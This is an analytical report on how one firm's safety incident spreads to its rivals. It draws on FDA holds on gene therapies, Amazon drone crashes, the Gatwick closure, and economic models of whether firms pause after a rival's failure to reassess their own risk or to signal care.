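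The technology bubble burst in the same period, which could have reduced research of every kind. Kapoor and Klueter think it was not the main cause of the decline, because patenting of antibody drugs did not fall. But their data can't show how much of it was an overreaction. Some firms may have reasonably concluded that gene therapy would take longer and cost more than they had expected, whichever vector they used.

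### Sarepta

Sarepta sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys boys' muscles. Elevidys uses a type of AAV called AAVrh74, which Sarepta also used in experimental treatments for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a related group of diseases.

By June 2025, two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys. Sarepta stopped supplying it for patients who could not walk. In July the company disclosed that a 51-year-old man in one of its limb-girdle muscular dystrophy trials had also died of acute liver failure about a month earlier. BioWorld (2025) reported that Sarepta's chief executive called this third death "not material".

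On 18 July the FDA placed a clinical hold on the limb-girdle trials and asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. It had to ask because a hold applies only to trials, and Elevidys was already on the market. The FDA announced that "the company refused to do so".

Sarepta and the FDA disagreed about what the products had in common. Sarepta said that the man had received a different dose, made by a different process, according to the patient group Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025). Global Genes reported that Sarepta also saw "no new or changed safety signals" in Duchenne patients who could walk. The FDA pointed out that all three patients had received the same type of virus and died of the same cause.

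The FDA also withdrew a "platform technology" designation it had granted Sarepta the month before. This designation can speed up reviews by letting a company reuse data from one product to support another. Sarepta had therefore benefited from its products' similarity before it tried to distinguish them.

Sarepta relented on 21 July and agreed to pause all US shipments from the end of the next day. It was already losing access to patients because Children's Hospital Los Angeles had stopped giving the treatment. Sarepta's partner Roche, which sells Elevidys outside the United States, paused shipments to some countries whose approvals relied on the FDA's.

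A week later, the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments for patients who could walk. Investigators had concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to the treatment, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). Shipments for other patients remained on hold. In November the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added its strongest type of warning for liver failure.

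Separating patients this way made medical sense because doctors set the dose by weight, and boys who can no longer walk tend to be older and heavier. At 100 trillion particles per kilogram, a 60 kg teenager receives three times as much virus as a 20 kg child.

Rivals that used other vectors fared much better than in 2003. The FDA did not name any other company's trials in its July announcement. On 16 June, after news of the second death, Sarepta's shares fell 42% while Solid Biosciences' rose more than 11%, according to MarketBeat. Solid was developing a competing Duchenne treatment that also used AAV, but with a different shell. Investors seem to have treated Solid as a substitute for Sarepta, although a single day's price change is weak evidence.

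Investors did see one risk that all these companies shared, because a stricter regulator can hurt every developer, whatever virus it uses. BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* reported that gene therapy makers' shares rose on news that Vinay Prasad, the FDA official in charge of their products, was leaving.

### Cases that emerged in 2026

In December 2026 doctors published a report on a girl under four who had died about 65 hours after receiving a gene therapy from Capsida Biotherapeutics. Capsida had altered the shell of an AAV so it could cross from the blood into the brain. The girl's brain swelled, and the post-mortem pointed to damaged blood vessels, according to Huxiu's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026). Capsida closed her trial and a Parkinson's disease trial that used the same shell. No one in the Parkinson's trial had yet received a dose.

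In Capsida's earlier animal tests, monkeys that received about twice the girl's dose looked normal months later. Researchers then repeated the work with a higher dose and different preventive drugs, and examined the brains after three days. They found swelling, and one monkey died. It is unclear which change explains the different result. But another company with a similar shell would have reason to repeat its own tests, since passing the original kind was evidently not enough to rule out harm.

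The FDA also twice stopped trials of Regenxbio's treatment for Hunter syndrome, an inherited disease. In January, it stopped trials of both that treatment and the company's similar one for Hurler syndrome after a child given the Hurler treatment developed a brain tumour. In August, investigators found masses on the spines of five patients who had received the Hunter treatment three to six years earlier, though the company considered the masses probably benign (Alvarado (2026), in *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*).

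Three months later, Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients who had received Zolgensma, its treatment for spinal muscular atrophy (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). Zolgensma and the Hunter treatment use the same type of AAV, so each company's cases are relevant to the other. However, thousands of children have received Zolgensma, and some would have developed tumours anyway. To tell whether nine is too many, researchers need to know how many cases to expect in similar children who did not receive it.

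Two deaths in China show that the secrecy NIH uncovered in 2000 persists. In July 2026, journalists revealed the undisclosed death of a six-year-old girl after an experimental gene therapy (Gesund.at's *Gentherapie im Fokus* (2026)). Two weeks later, HuidaGene acknowledged that a boy with Duchenne had died about a year earlier after receiving a high dose of AAV in its trial. HuidaGene said the hospital had reported the case to its ethics committee on time, but that report did not warn other developers who were giving patients similar doses.

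### What a pause costs patients

A pause can do more harm than the treatment if patients are likely to die while they wait. Suppose 30 children need a gene therapy that kills one in ten patients. Without a pause, three die on average. A six-month pause lets researchers remove the danger, but each child has a 20% chance of dying of the disease in that time, so six die on average. If the chance of dying while waiting were only 2%, the average would be less than one death and the pause would be worthwhile. Even at 20%, the pause could be justified if enough later patients benefited from the safer treatment.

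The 2003 terms for X-SCID followed this logic. A child with a well-matched bone marrow donor had a good alternative and little reason to risk leukaemia, but a child without one might have no other chance. The broader hold was harder to justify for patients with advanced cancer, because someone with months to live has little reason to fear a leukaemia that takes years to appear.

For Duchenne patients who could still walk, the 2025 pause in Elevidys shipments lasted about a week, which is short for a disease that progresses over years. But a boy who lost the ability to walk during a longer pause would also have lost his eligibility, because the FDA let shipments resume only for patients who could walk. How much he would have lost by missing treatment is uncertain, since Elevidys had missed its main goal in a large trial. A pause could not help boys who had already been treated. In BioCentury's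 *Another Jesse Gelsinger moment for gene therapy?* (2025), a patient advocate described "a 24/7 panic attack" for parents of treated boys who couldn't walk.

Restarting at a lower dose also carries risk. Patients usually develop antibodies to the viral vector after one treatment, so a second dose of the same vector is unlikely to work. A patient whose first dose is too low may get no benefit and lose their only chance of treatment.

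## Do drone accidents stop other drone operators?

Drone accidents have usually stopped only the operator involved. Amazon has halted deliveries after some of its drones crashed, and a company that flies drone light shows had to stop performing after one of its drones injured a child in 2024. No competitor is known to have paused in either case. But nobody found out who was responsible for the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018, and the new restrictions that followed applied to every drone user in Britain.

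### Amazon's delivery drones

In November 2024, Amazon began delivering to customers in Texas and Arizona with the MK30, a six-propeller drone that flies itself. On 16 December, two MK30s crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), both drones were about 200 feet up and preparing to land when their lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, gave false readings. The software therefore registered a landing and switched off the propellers.

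Amazon's previous model also had two metal switches underneath that pressed in on touchdown, and its software required two of the three sensors to agree before it registered a landing. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. It denied that they would necessarily have prevented the crashes, and said it had found other ways to serve the same purpose.

The NTSB blamed one of the crashes on "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's copy of the finding, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Claims Journal reported that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

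Amazon kept delivering for another month and then stopped on 17 January 2025, according to Commercial UAV News. FLYING's *Amazon Temporarily Pauses Drone Delivery Service* reported that the company said the crashes were not the "primary reason". Amazon said it was concerned that dust around Phoenix could distort altitude readings, although it told Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that this had caused no safety problems in flight. On 12 March, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved changes to the altitude-sensing system. These changes addressed the same kind of fault that had caused the December crashes. Deliveries resumed around the end of March, after about ten weeks.

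On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones hit the same construction crane near Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area from rooftops twice a day, in the morning and around midday, according to the NTSB's factual report, as reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:58 | Amazon's crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
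| 7:30 to 8:00 | Workers raise the crane, which later reaches about 197 feet |
| 9:49 | A drone on a route planned at about 200 feet hits the crane |
| 9:58 | A second drone hits it |

On that schedule, a crane raised just after the morning scan could stand in the drones' path for about five hours before Amazon checked again. The crane's operator was still examining the first impact when the second drone arrived, nine minutes later according to the time in that drone's record on NTSB Reports.

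Amazon paused its drones in Arizona, Shepardson reported for Reuters, and resumed deliveries on 3 October. It said it had found no fault with "the drones or the technology that supports them" and had added inspections to look for cranes, according to AOPA, an association of US pilots and aircraft owners. Amazon had advertised the MK30's ability to detect and avoid obstacles, and its statement does not explain why neither drone avoided a stationary crane. The pause was much shorter than the one in January, probably because Amazon could add inspections at once but had needed the FAA's approval for the altitude-sensing changes.

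Wing (owned by Google's parent, Alphabet) and Zipline, two other large drone delivery companies, are not known to have paused or changed anything after any of these crashes. Toyota and Nvidia stopped testing self-driving cars after Uber's crash in 2018, but that crash killed someone, while Amazon's injured nobody. Amazon's competitors also had little reason to stop after the Oregon crashes, because the fault was in Amazon's own software. The crane collisions were more relevant to them, since any operator that flies low over a city could miss a newly raised crane. Wing and Zipline may have checked their own procedures privately.

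### More crashes in 2026

Amazon's drones have continued to crash. In February 2026 one of its MK30 drones hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas (Daleo, *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas*). On 20 November an Amazon drone clipped a fibre-optic cable as it took off after delivering shampoo in suburban Detroit, then lost a propeller and damaged a neighbour's garage (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). Amazon called such incidents "extremely rare" and said it made nearly 6,000 drone deliveries a day. It is unclear whether it paused any deliveries.

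The Detroit crash resembled an incident a year earlier. In November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas, but made a controlled landing. The NTSB decided the incident was too minor to investigate. Amazon had this warning, but any changes it made afterwards did not prevent the Detroit crash.

Overhead cables are more dangerous for some companies' drones than for others. Amazon's MK30 drops its packages from about 13 feet, so it has to descend among the wires and climb out again. Zipline's newer drone stays about 300 feet up and lowers the package on a line. An accident that depends on flying close to the ground is therefore weaker evidence of a problem with Zipline's aircraft than with Amazon's.

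Wing kept expanding after the Richardson crash. A few weeks later, in March 2026, it announced that it would start delivering in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet’s Wing Drones to Start Silicon Valley Deliveries* (2026). In August the FAA (2026) completed its environmental review of Wing's plan for Houston, which allows for up to 75 sites with up to 24 drones each, or 1,800 drones in all. The FAA had reached a similar decision for Amazon's Texas deliveries in January, in its *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision for Environmental Assessment* (2026). The crashes did not stop either company's expansion, though these decisions reveal little about how the FAA judged them, because environmental reviews deal with matters such as noise.

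### The Orlando light show

On 21 December 2024, drones collided and fell during a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed heart surgery. The operator, Sky Elements, had launched 500 drones weighing about two pounds each.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes several errors in setting up the show. A few drones did not accept their launch data at first, and the crew restarted the whole fleet shortly before take-off. Nobody sent the drones the file containing their final flight paths. The show's layout was also rotated by 7 degrees, which would put a drone 100 metres from the centre of rotation about 12 metres out of place. The rotation brought the virtual fence, the boundary meant to contain the drones, too close to the audience. Sky Elements normally set the fence at 1 metre, but it was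 set at 5 metres for this show, which reduced the safety area further.

The FAA suspended the waiver that Sky Elements needed for its shows, but the suspension applied only to that company. According to FOX 35's *FAA announces suspension restricting drone company after holiday show mishap*, the waiver exempted Sky Elements from standard limits, including the rule against one pilot controlling several drones.

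It is less clear whether customers also turned away from other companies. DroneDJ's *FAA cracks down on drone company after Orlando show mishap* (2024) reported "widespread cancellations of drone shows nationwide", but Sky Elements performed across the country, so its suspension alone would have cancelled many shows. The Dallas Observer reported, for example, that the organisers of a New Year's Eve event in Dallas dropped the drones and kept the fireworks, but they appear to have booked Sky Elements. No other company is known to have lost a booking.

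Sky Elements proposed allowing more setup time, giving its pilots more training and having a senior pilot confirm every step before a show. Other show companies could benefit from the same precautions, because any rushed crew can forget to send a file. It is unclear whether the FAA asked them to make similar changes. The FAA later let Sky Elements fly at the Universal Orlando theme park again, according to WOGX's *Universal Orlando drones*.

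### Gatwick

At about 9 p.m. on 19 December 2018, people reported two drones near Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport, and the airport closed its runway. It reopened the runway at 3 a.m. but closed it again 45 minutes later after more sightings (Pickering, 2018, *Chaos at Gatwick Airport as drones close runway*). Fortune (2018) reported that police had counted almost 50 sightings by the afternoon of the 20th, some possibly duplicates. Flights did not resume until 21 December.

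The closure affected about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The airline easyJet, which cancelled more than 400 flights, put its cost at £15 million. Police arrested a local couple, released them without charge and later agreed to pay them £200,000 in damages and legal costs. The police closed the case in September 2019 without identifying anyone responsible.

Airline and pilot groups were calling for tougher laws before the runway reopened, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2018). In March 2019 the government extended the no-fly zone around airports from 1 km to roughly 5 km. A photographer or roof inspector working 3 km from an airport now needed the airport's permission to fly a drone, although nobody had accused them of wrongdoing. In November 2019 the government began requiring owners of all but the lightest drones to register, and the people who flew them to pass an online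 test.

Some of these changes were under way before the Gatwick closure. The government passed the registration rule in May 2018 and consulted on further drone laws that summer. The closure probably helped get the no-fly zone extended and sped up the change. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, tightened the software limits that keep its drones away from European airports in February 2019, but it had introduced the same system in the United States the previous autumn.

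Flying a drone beside Gatwick's runway was already illegal, so the wider zone mainly restricted people who obeyed the law, and it is unlikely to deter someone who intends to close an airport. It does make a suspicious drone easier to recognise, because police can question anyone flying within 5 km without permission.

### Why only Gatwick affected everyone

| | Amazon's crashes | Orlando show | Gatwick |
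|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Amazon | Sky Elements | Unknown |
| Permission to fly | FAA authorises each company | FAA grants each company a waiver | Hobbyists needed none away from airports and other restricted areas |
| Official action | Investigations of Amazon | Suspension of Sky Elements' waiver | Wider no-fly zones for all users |
| Known effect on other operators | None | None | Fewer places to fly without permission |

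When investigators can name the operator, regulators and customers have someone specific to blame, but no operator was identified at Gatwick. Even if police had found the culprit, the government would probably still have extended the no-fly zone, because almost anyone could buy a drone and do the same thing. Gatwick also differed from the American cases in how people got permission to fly, which may have mattered more than whether the operator was identified.

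Companies such as Amazon and Wing each need their own authorisation, which specifies what they may fly and where. Wing had to ask to amend its operating permission to deliver in Atlanta, according to the FAA's *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026). If the FAA came to doubt Amazon's safety, it could restrict Amazon and leave Wing alone. Barnett and King noted that a common policy is administratively convenient, but this matters much less if the regulator already deals with each firm separately. Britain had no individual permissions to withdraw from its hobbyists in 2018, so it could only change the rules for everyone.

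A regulator that issues separate permissions can act against one firm alone, but it doesn't have to. The FDA also authorises gene therapy trials individually, and in January 2003 it stopped 27 at once because they shared a suspected cause of harm. If investigators traced a crash to a drone or a control program that several show companies used, the FAA could likewise suspend all their waivers. Acting only against the firm at fault also puts no pressure on the others to check whether they could make the same mistake.

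A general rule could make it easier for one company's crash to affect the rest. The FAA has proposed common conditions, known as Part 108, for drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight. AOPA submitted its objections on 3 October 2025, two days after the crane collisions, and cited the collisions as grounds to question drone operators' collision-avoidance technology. It wanted drones to be able to detect nearby aircraft that do not broadcast their position, and equipment for that would cost every operator money.

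The FAA reopened comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026, and a draft rule went to the White House for review in July, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Amazon's crash may have strengthened AOPA's case, but AOPA had opposed similar ideas since 2022. The rule was still pending when the November crash in Michigan drew attention to the whole industry's growth, as Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* noted.

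It is harder to tell whether the public sees drones as one technology or several. No known survey compares trust in delivery drones before and after one of these accidents, as AAA's surveys did for self-driving cars. Share prices don't help much, because drone delivery is a tiny part of Amazon's and Alphabet's businesses and Zipline has raised its money privately. Neither the Gatwick nor the Orlando incident is known to have led to restrictions on delivery companies in particular, which is weak evidence that officials, at least, distinguish between uses of drones.

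Amazon has argued that delivery companies share a reputation. In its response to the Part 108 proposal, Amazon opposed letting any of them operate under the lighter of two sets of requirements. It said that a single high standard "fosters public trust", according to UAS Vision's *Amazon Comments on Proposed FAA Drone Regulations*. Amazon also has a commercial reason for this position, because stricter requirements are harder for small competitors to meet.

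Accidents could become much more common as deliveries increase. If one delivery in a million ended in a crash, Amazon's current 6,000 deliveries a day would lead to about two crashes a year. At its target of 500 million deliveries a year by 2030, the same rate would lead to 500 crashes a year. People who regularly hear about drones hitting houses may pay less attention to which company was flying them.

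## When one firm pauses after a rival's incident, is it reassessing its own risk or sending a signal?

A firm that stops work after a rival's accident may have started to doubt its own product, may want to look careful, or may fear an order or a lawsuit if it carries on. Nvidia's pause in March 2018 fits all three motives. The company said it wanted to learn from the Uber crash. It was also selling chips to Uber, and it would have struggled to defend itself if one of its own test cars had hit someone that week.

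A firm's motive for pausing affects what the pause is likely to achieve. A developer that doubts its sensors has a reason to stay off the road until it has tested them, while one that wants to look careful can return once press coverage fades.

The case for reassessment is that rivals have much in common. They often buy from the same suppliers, hire from one another and face the same engineering problems, so an accident at one firm gives the others information they could not safely have produced themselves. On this view, pausing to work out what the accident means for them is ordinary prudence, and any good publicity is a by-product.

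Sceptics can reply that firms tend to pause within days, when nobody knows the cause and there is little to reassess. A firm can also search its records, rerun its simulations and inspect its parts while it keeps operating, so wanting to check its own risk does not by itself explain the pause. Customers and officials rarely see an internal review, but they notice when the cars disappear from the road. Signalling is therefore a natural explanation for a quick, public pause.

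A firm that pauses for fear of blame is trying to avoid a particular penalty rather than improve its general standing. If it carries on and then has the same accident, lawyers will argue that it ignored a warning. A firm that offers to stop may also get better terms than one that waits for the regulator to act.

### What a pause is worth

An invented example shows how these motives combine. Suppose a bystander firm needs four weeks to find out whether its product has the flaw that caused a rival's accident. It can stop work while it checks, at a cost of $8 million, or keep operating. If it keeps operating and the flaw is there, the flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $500 million accident before the check is finished. Write *q* for the chance that the firm shares the flaw. On safety grounds alone, stopping is worthwhile if

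*q* × 0.1 × $500 million > $8 million,

which means that *q* must be above 16%. Firm A uses many of the same parts as the rival and puts its own chance at 20%. Firm B has a different design and puts its chance at 5%.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sharing the flaw | 20% | 5% |
| Expected accident costs avoided by pausing | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost of pausing | $8 million | $8 million |
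| Net result on safety alone | +$2 million | −$5.5 million |
| Net result if being seen to pause is worth $6 million | +$8 million | +$0.5 million |

If safety were the only consideration, Firm A would pause and Firm B would carry on. If customers and officials reward a pause with goodwill worth $6 million, the threshold for *q* falls from 16% to 4%, and both firms pause. Outsiders then see two identical pauses, even though Firm A has four times as much reason to worry.

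The threat of an order to stop can have the same effect. Suppose nobody rewards a pause, but if Firm B carries on, there is a 50% chance that the regulator will impose an eight-week stop costing the firm $16 million. Carrying on then costs Firm B $9.25 million on average, made up of $8 million from the possible order and $1.25 million from the accident risk it still runs if no order comes. Pausing costs $8 million, so Firm B will pause voluntarily if it expects that to satisfy the regulator.

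Blame makes an accident more expensive. If courts and customers penalized a firm for ignoring a warning, raising the cost of the same accident to $900 million, the firm would pause on safety grounds whenever *q* was above about 9%. Firm B would still carry on, but a firm with a 10% chance of sharing the flaw would now pause.

Real firms don't know *q* this precisely, especially in the first week. A firm that cannot tell whether its chance is 5% or 20% might reasonably stop until the first findings arrive and then decide again. A short pause can therefore be an honest reassessment if something happened during it to settle the firm's doubts.

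### Why a cheap pause tells outsiders little

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action like this reveals anything about the person or firm that takes it. He considers employers who cannot tell good applicants from weak ones before hiring them. A weak worker is worth 1 unit to the employer and a good one 2. Applicants can buy education, which in this model does not improve their work. The same amount of education costs a good applicant half as much as a weak one, perhaps because good applicants find studying easier.

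Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weak applicant would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't get the education. A good applicant would spend only 0.75 for the same raise, so he does, and employers can tell the two apart. If employers required only 0.8 units, both kinds of applicant would get the education, and employers couldn't use it to distinguish them. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two.

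In general, a signal works only if sending it is less of a burden for those who have the quality it is supposed to show. Otherwise, Spence writes, "everyone will invest in the signal in exactly the same way". *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), published by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences when Spence shared the Nobel prize in economics, gives a corporate example. Managers may pay dividends, even when shareholders owe more tax on them than on capital gains, because the extra tax makes the payment a credible sign of high profits.

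By this standard, a pause is a poor way to show that a product is safe. A pause costs least for the firm most likely to share the flaw, because that firm gains the most by stopping. In the example above, pausing on safety grounds costs Firm B $5.5 million and leaves Firm A $2 million better off, counting the accidents avoided. An investor who knew this would suspect that the firm that paused shares the flaw. Investors may have reasoned this way in 2018, when Nvidia's shares fell further than the market after news of its pause.

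A pause can more plausibly show that a firm cares about avoiding harm. Suppose two firms each have a 10% chance of sharing the flaw. The careful firm counts an accident as a $700 million loss, which includes harm to strangers as well as its own bills, while the careless firm counts only the $300 million it would have to pay. A four-week pause is worth $7 million to the careful firm and $3 million to the careless one, so neither would pause on those grounds alone if pausing cost $8 million.

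| Cost of pausing | Reward for being seen to pause | Careful firm | Careless firm | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | None | Carries on | Carries on | Nothing |
| $8 million | $3 million | Pauses | Carries on | Which firm is careful |
| $8 million | $6 million | Pauses | Pauses | Nothing |
| $2 million | Any | Pauses | Pauses | Nothing |

If the pause costs $8 million, it distinguishes the firms only when the reward is between $1 million and $5 million. A larger reward attracts imitators, and a cheap pause attracts them even without a reward. A less careful developer could easily have matched Nvidia's five-car pause, though Nvidia may still have been sincere. Waymo would have sent a much clearer signal by suspending a paid service in 2023, because the cost would have deterred imitators.

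What a pause signals also depends on what outsiders expect. Spence's model also allows an outcome in which employers read nothing into education and no applicant gets it. Similarly, if nobody expects a firm to stop after a rival's accident, carrying on doesn't damage its reputation. But once several firms have stopped, the next may stop only to avoid being the exception.

Spence's job applicants enter the market rarely, so they have no reputation for honest signalling to protect, whereas a company may deal with the same regulator for decades. A company that does nothing during a pause could lose the regulator's trust if officials can later find out, but it risks much less if there is no record of what it did.

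### What an observer can check

Outsiders cannot see a firm's estimate of *q*, but they can see which firms paused. If firms are reassessing their own risk, those that share the suspected cause should be much more likely to pause than the rest. If they are signalling, the firms that pause should be those with a well-known reputation to protect or very little work to interrupt, whether or not they share the suspected cause. If they are trying to avoid an order, the firms that pause should be those overseen by the regulator considering one. This test may have to wait until investigators establish the cause, which can take months and took twenty months after the Uber crash.

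When a firm resumes also helps show why it paused. A firm reassessing its own risk should resume when investigators or its own engineers have assessed that risk. If it resumes before there are any findings and has no test results of its own to report, it probably paused for another reason. An early return can still be sound, though, if the firm has confirmed that it never used the part that failed.

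The best evidence of whether a firm is reassessing its own risk or sending a signal is what it examined and changed during the pause. A firm that rewrites the procedure that failed at its rival, or retrains its staff for the same emergency, has done most of what a sincere reassessment would require, even if it paused for appearances. A pause that leads to no changes is harder to interpret, because a thorough check may find nothing wrong. In that case the firm could still describe the tests it ran and their results.

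How much a pause costs a firm indicates how strong its reasons were, but not what they were. A utility that shuts a reactor for two months must expect a large benefit, but that benefit could be a safer plant or a satisfied regulator. A firm might pause for any reason, including very mild concern, if pausing costs it little.

A firm that does not publicly announce its pause cannot be trying to impress the public, although it may have told a regulator or an important customer. A public announcement is weaker evidence that a firm is sending a signal, because investors may need to know about the pause and passengers will notice anyway if a service stops running.

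None of these checks covers the firms that did not pause. Some of those firms may have examined their products more thoroughly than the firms that paused, so a list of pauses is a poor measure of how much an industry learned from the incident.

### Drug companies and their rivals' failures

Drug development offers much better data on reassessment than road testing does, because companies disclose which drugs they are testing and when they abandon them. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 projects from 1997 to 2014, each testing one drug for one disease. All were in phase II, typically the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger examined whether companies were more likely to abandon a project in the two quarters after a rival's project failed, compared with projects of the same age for the same disease that had no such news.

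A rival's failure helps a firm by removing a competitor, but it may also show that a whole approach doesn't work. To separate these effects, Krieger sorted rivals by the disease they were treating and the biological mechanism their drug used.

| Rival's failed project | Change in the rate of abandonment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | +109% | +72% to +155% |
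| Different disease, same mechanism | +17% | +5% to +31% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | −5% | −14% to +5% |

Companies reacted strongly when the failed drug closely resembled their own, slightly when it shared only the mechanism, and not measurably when it shared only the disease. This is the expected pattern if the companies were reassessing their own risk. Signalling is an unlikely explanation because abandoning a drug tends to disappoint investors and earns a company little public credit.

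Most projects continued even after the closest failures. Companies normally abandoned about 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even at double that rate, about 95% would still be running after six months. So a drug company that continues after a rival's failure is behaving normally, and may well have considered the news.

How much a company should react depends on how much it already knows. In Krieger's model, a company's estimate of its chance of success is

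*u* × public evidence + (1 − *u*) × its own evidence,

where *u*, between 0 and 1, is how uncertain it still is about its own project. Suppose a rival's failure cuts the success rate suggested by public evidence from 40% to 20%. A company with a new project and a *u* of 0.8 would lower its estimate by 16 percentage points. One with years of its own results and a *u* of 0.2 would lower it by only 4. The data fit this prediction. Projects in phase III, the final stage of trials, showed no measurable reaction when a rival failed in phase II. By the same reasoning, Waymo had less to learn from Cruise's crash in 2023 than a developer with a handful of test cars would have had.

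Some of these abandonments probably reflect coincidence rather than learning, because two similar drugs may fail for the same reason at about the same time, with each company reacting to its own trial. But such coincidences are unlikely to account for a doubling. Krieger found no increase in abandonment in the three quarters before a rival's announcement, and the reaction to the closest failures came almost entirely in the six months after it. If coinciding trials were driving the results, the reaction should also have been strongest for projects that entered phase II within a year of the rival's, but it was largest among companies that had started earlier.

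A few companies said publicly what had changed their minds. In spring 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing "the failure of a competitor's trial". Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition. Across the whole sample, Krieger estimates that phase II trials would have run for another 1,683 project-quarters, or 3.7% longer, if companies had not learned from competitors' failures, and that this learning led them to redirect more than $2 billion.

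Abandoning a drug differs from pausing for safety because the company is mostly asking whether the drug will work well enough to sell. A failed trial also often gives it more evidence than a car crash does in the first few days. Public tragedy may also make firms less selective in how they respond. After the French leukaemia cases, even some companies that did not use the suspect method cut back. Ordinary trial failures put far less pressure on executives to respond to anything beyond the technical result.

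### Recalls that arrive together

Carmakers issuing recalls show much more concern with appearances. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,117 recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. On average, a cluster had a leading recall and 7.6 others over 34 days.

To identify clusters, the researchers used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely. A common version is

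rate of recalls at time *t* = *μ* + Σ *α* e<sup>−*β*(*t* − *tᵢ*)</sup>

where *μ* is the background rate and the *tᵢ* are the dates of earlier recalls. Each recall raises the rate by *α*, and *β* determines how quickly the effect fades. If recalls had nothing to do with one another, *α* would be zero.

Investors punished the first company in a cluster of recalls as much as 67% more than those that followed. For instance, if a follower lost 0.6% of its share value, the leader could lose 1.0%. The advantage of following shrank as time passed after the first recall, and the leader's penalty grew with the time since the previous cluster ended. A car maker that has found a defect can therefore limit its loss in share value by waiting for another company to announce a recall and then quickly announcing its own.

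On that reading, the car maker learned nothing about its own product from the rival's recall. The recall only gave it cover for an announcement it would have had to make eventually, and its customers kept driving defective cars while it waited.

Recalls can also cluster for better reasons. Car makers that had all fitted Takata's defective airbags had good cause to recall cars at around the same time. A recall at one company could also prompt another to inspect a similar part and discover a fault it had not known about, which would be a clear case of reassessment. The lower penalty for followers isn't enough to establish why they issued recalls when they did, because investors might be less surprised by a recall that comes after several others.

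The date each company learned of its defect would help distinguish these explanations. If a company knew weeks before the leading recall, it was probably waiting, but if it found out afterwards, that recall may have prompted its search. NHTSA does not require car makers to report the date, as Wowak, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in an article by the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business. The FDA can measure how long companies take to recall the products it regulates, which makes delay harder to hide. Wowak wants NHTSA to require the date too.

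Other research on recalls suggests that publicity influences safety decisions when managers have a choice. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022) reports that news coverage affected the number of voluntary recalls but not the number of mandatory ones. The effect appeared only for severe defects, so managers do not seem to have recalled harmless products just because of news coverage.

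A decision made partly for the public can still lead to real improvement. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied the recalls of every car maker that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls reduced a company's later mandated recalls more than mandated ones did. They think this is partly because companies learn less deeply from a mandated recall, when they may do only what the regulator requires. The study covers companies' responses to their own defects, which are easier to learn from than a rival's, and well-run companies may be more likely to issue voluntary recalls. Still, the result gives some reason to expect more improvement from a voluntary pause than from a mandated one.

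### Comparing the pauses

The pauses in nuclear power, self-driving cars and gene therapy differ widely on the checks described above.

| Pause | Shared the suspected cause? | Waited for findings? | Examined or changed | Cost | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox reactors, 1979 | Yes, the same reactor design | Until the NRC approved specific changes, but not until the main inquiries ended | Emergency pumps, procedures, automatic shutdown and training | High: up to 20 days at Oconee, about two months at Rancho Seco | NRC |
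| Toyota, 2018 | Not Uber's software, but it also relied on test drivers | Unclear | Time for drivers to recover; no disclosed technical change | Low: no fares lost | Toyota, within two days |
| Nvidia, 2018 | Supplied Uber's chips, which investigators did not blame | Unclear | No disclosed change | Low: five cars | Nvidia, after about a week |
| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride, 2018 | Not Uber's software | No | City reviewed safety procedures and routes | Low: about a week of testing | City of Boston |
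| US trials using retroviruses in blood stem cells, 2003 | Yes, the same vector type and cell type | Until the FDA had reviewed each trial | Warnings to patients and blood monitoring | High: months of delay for patients | FDA |

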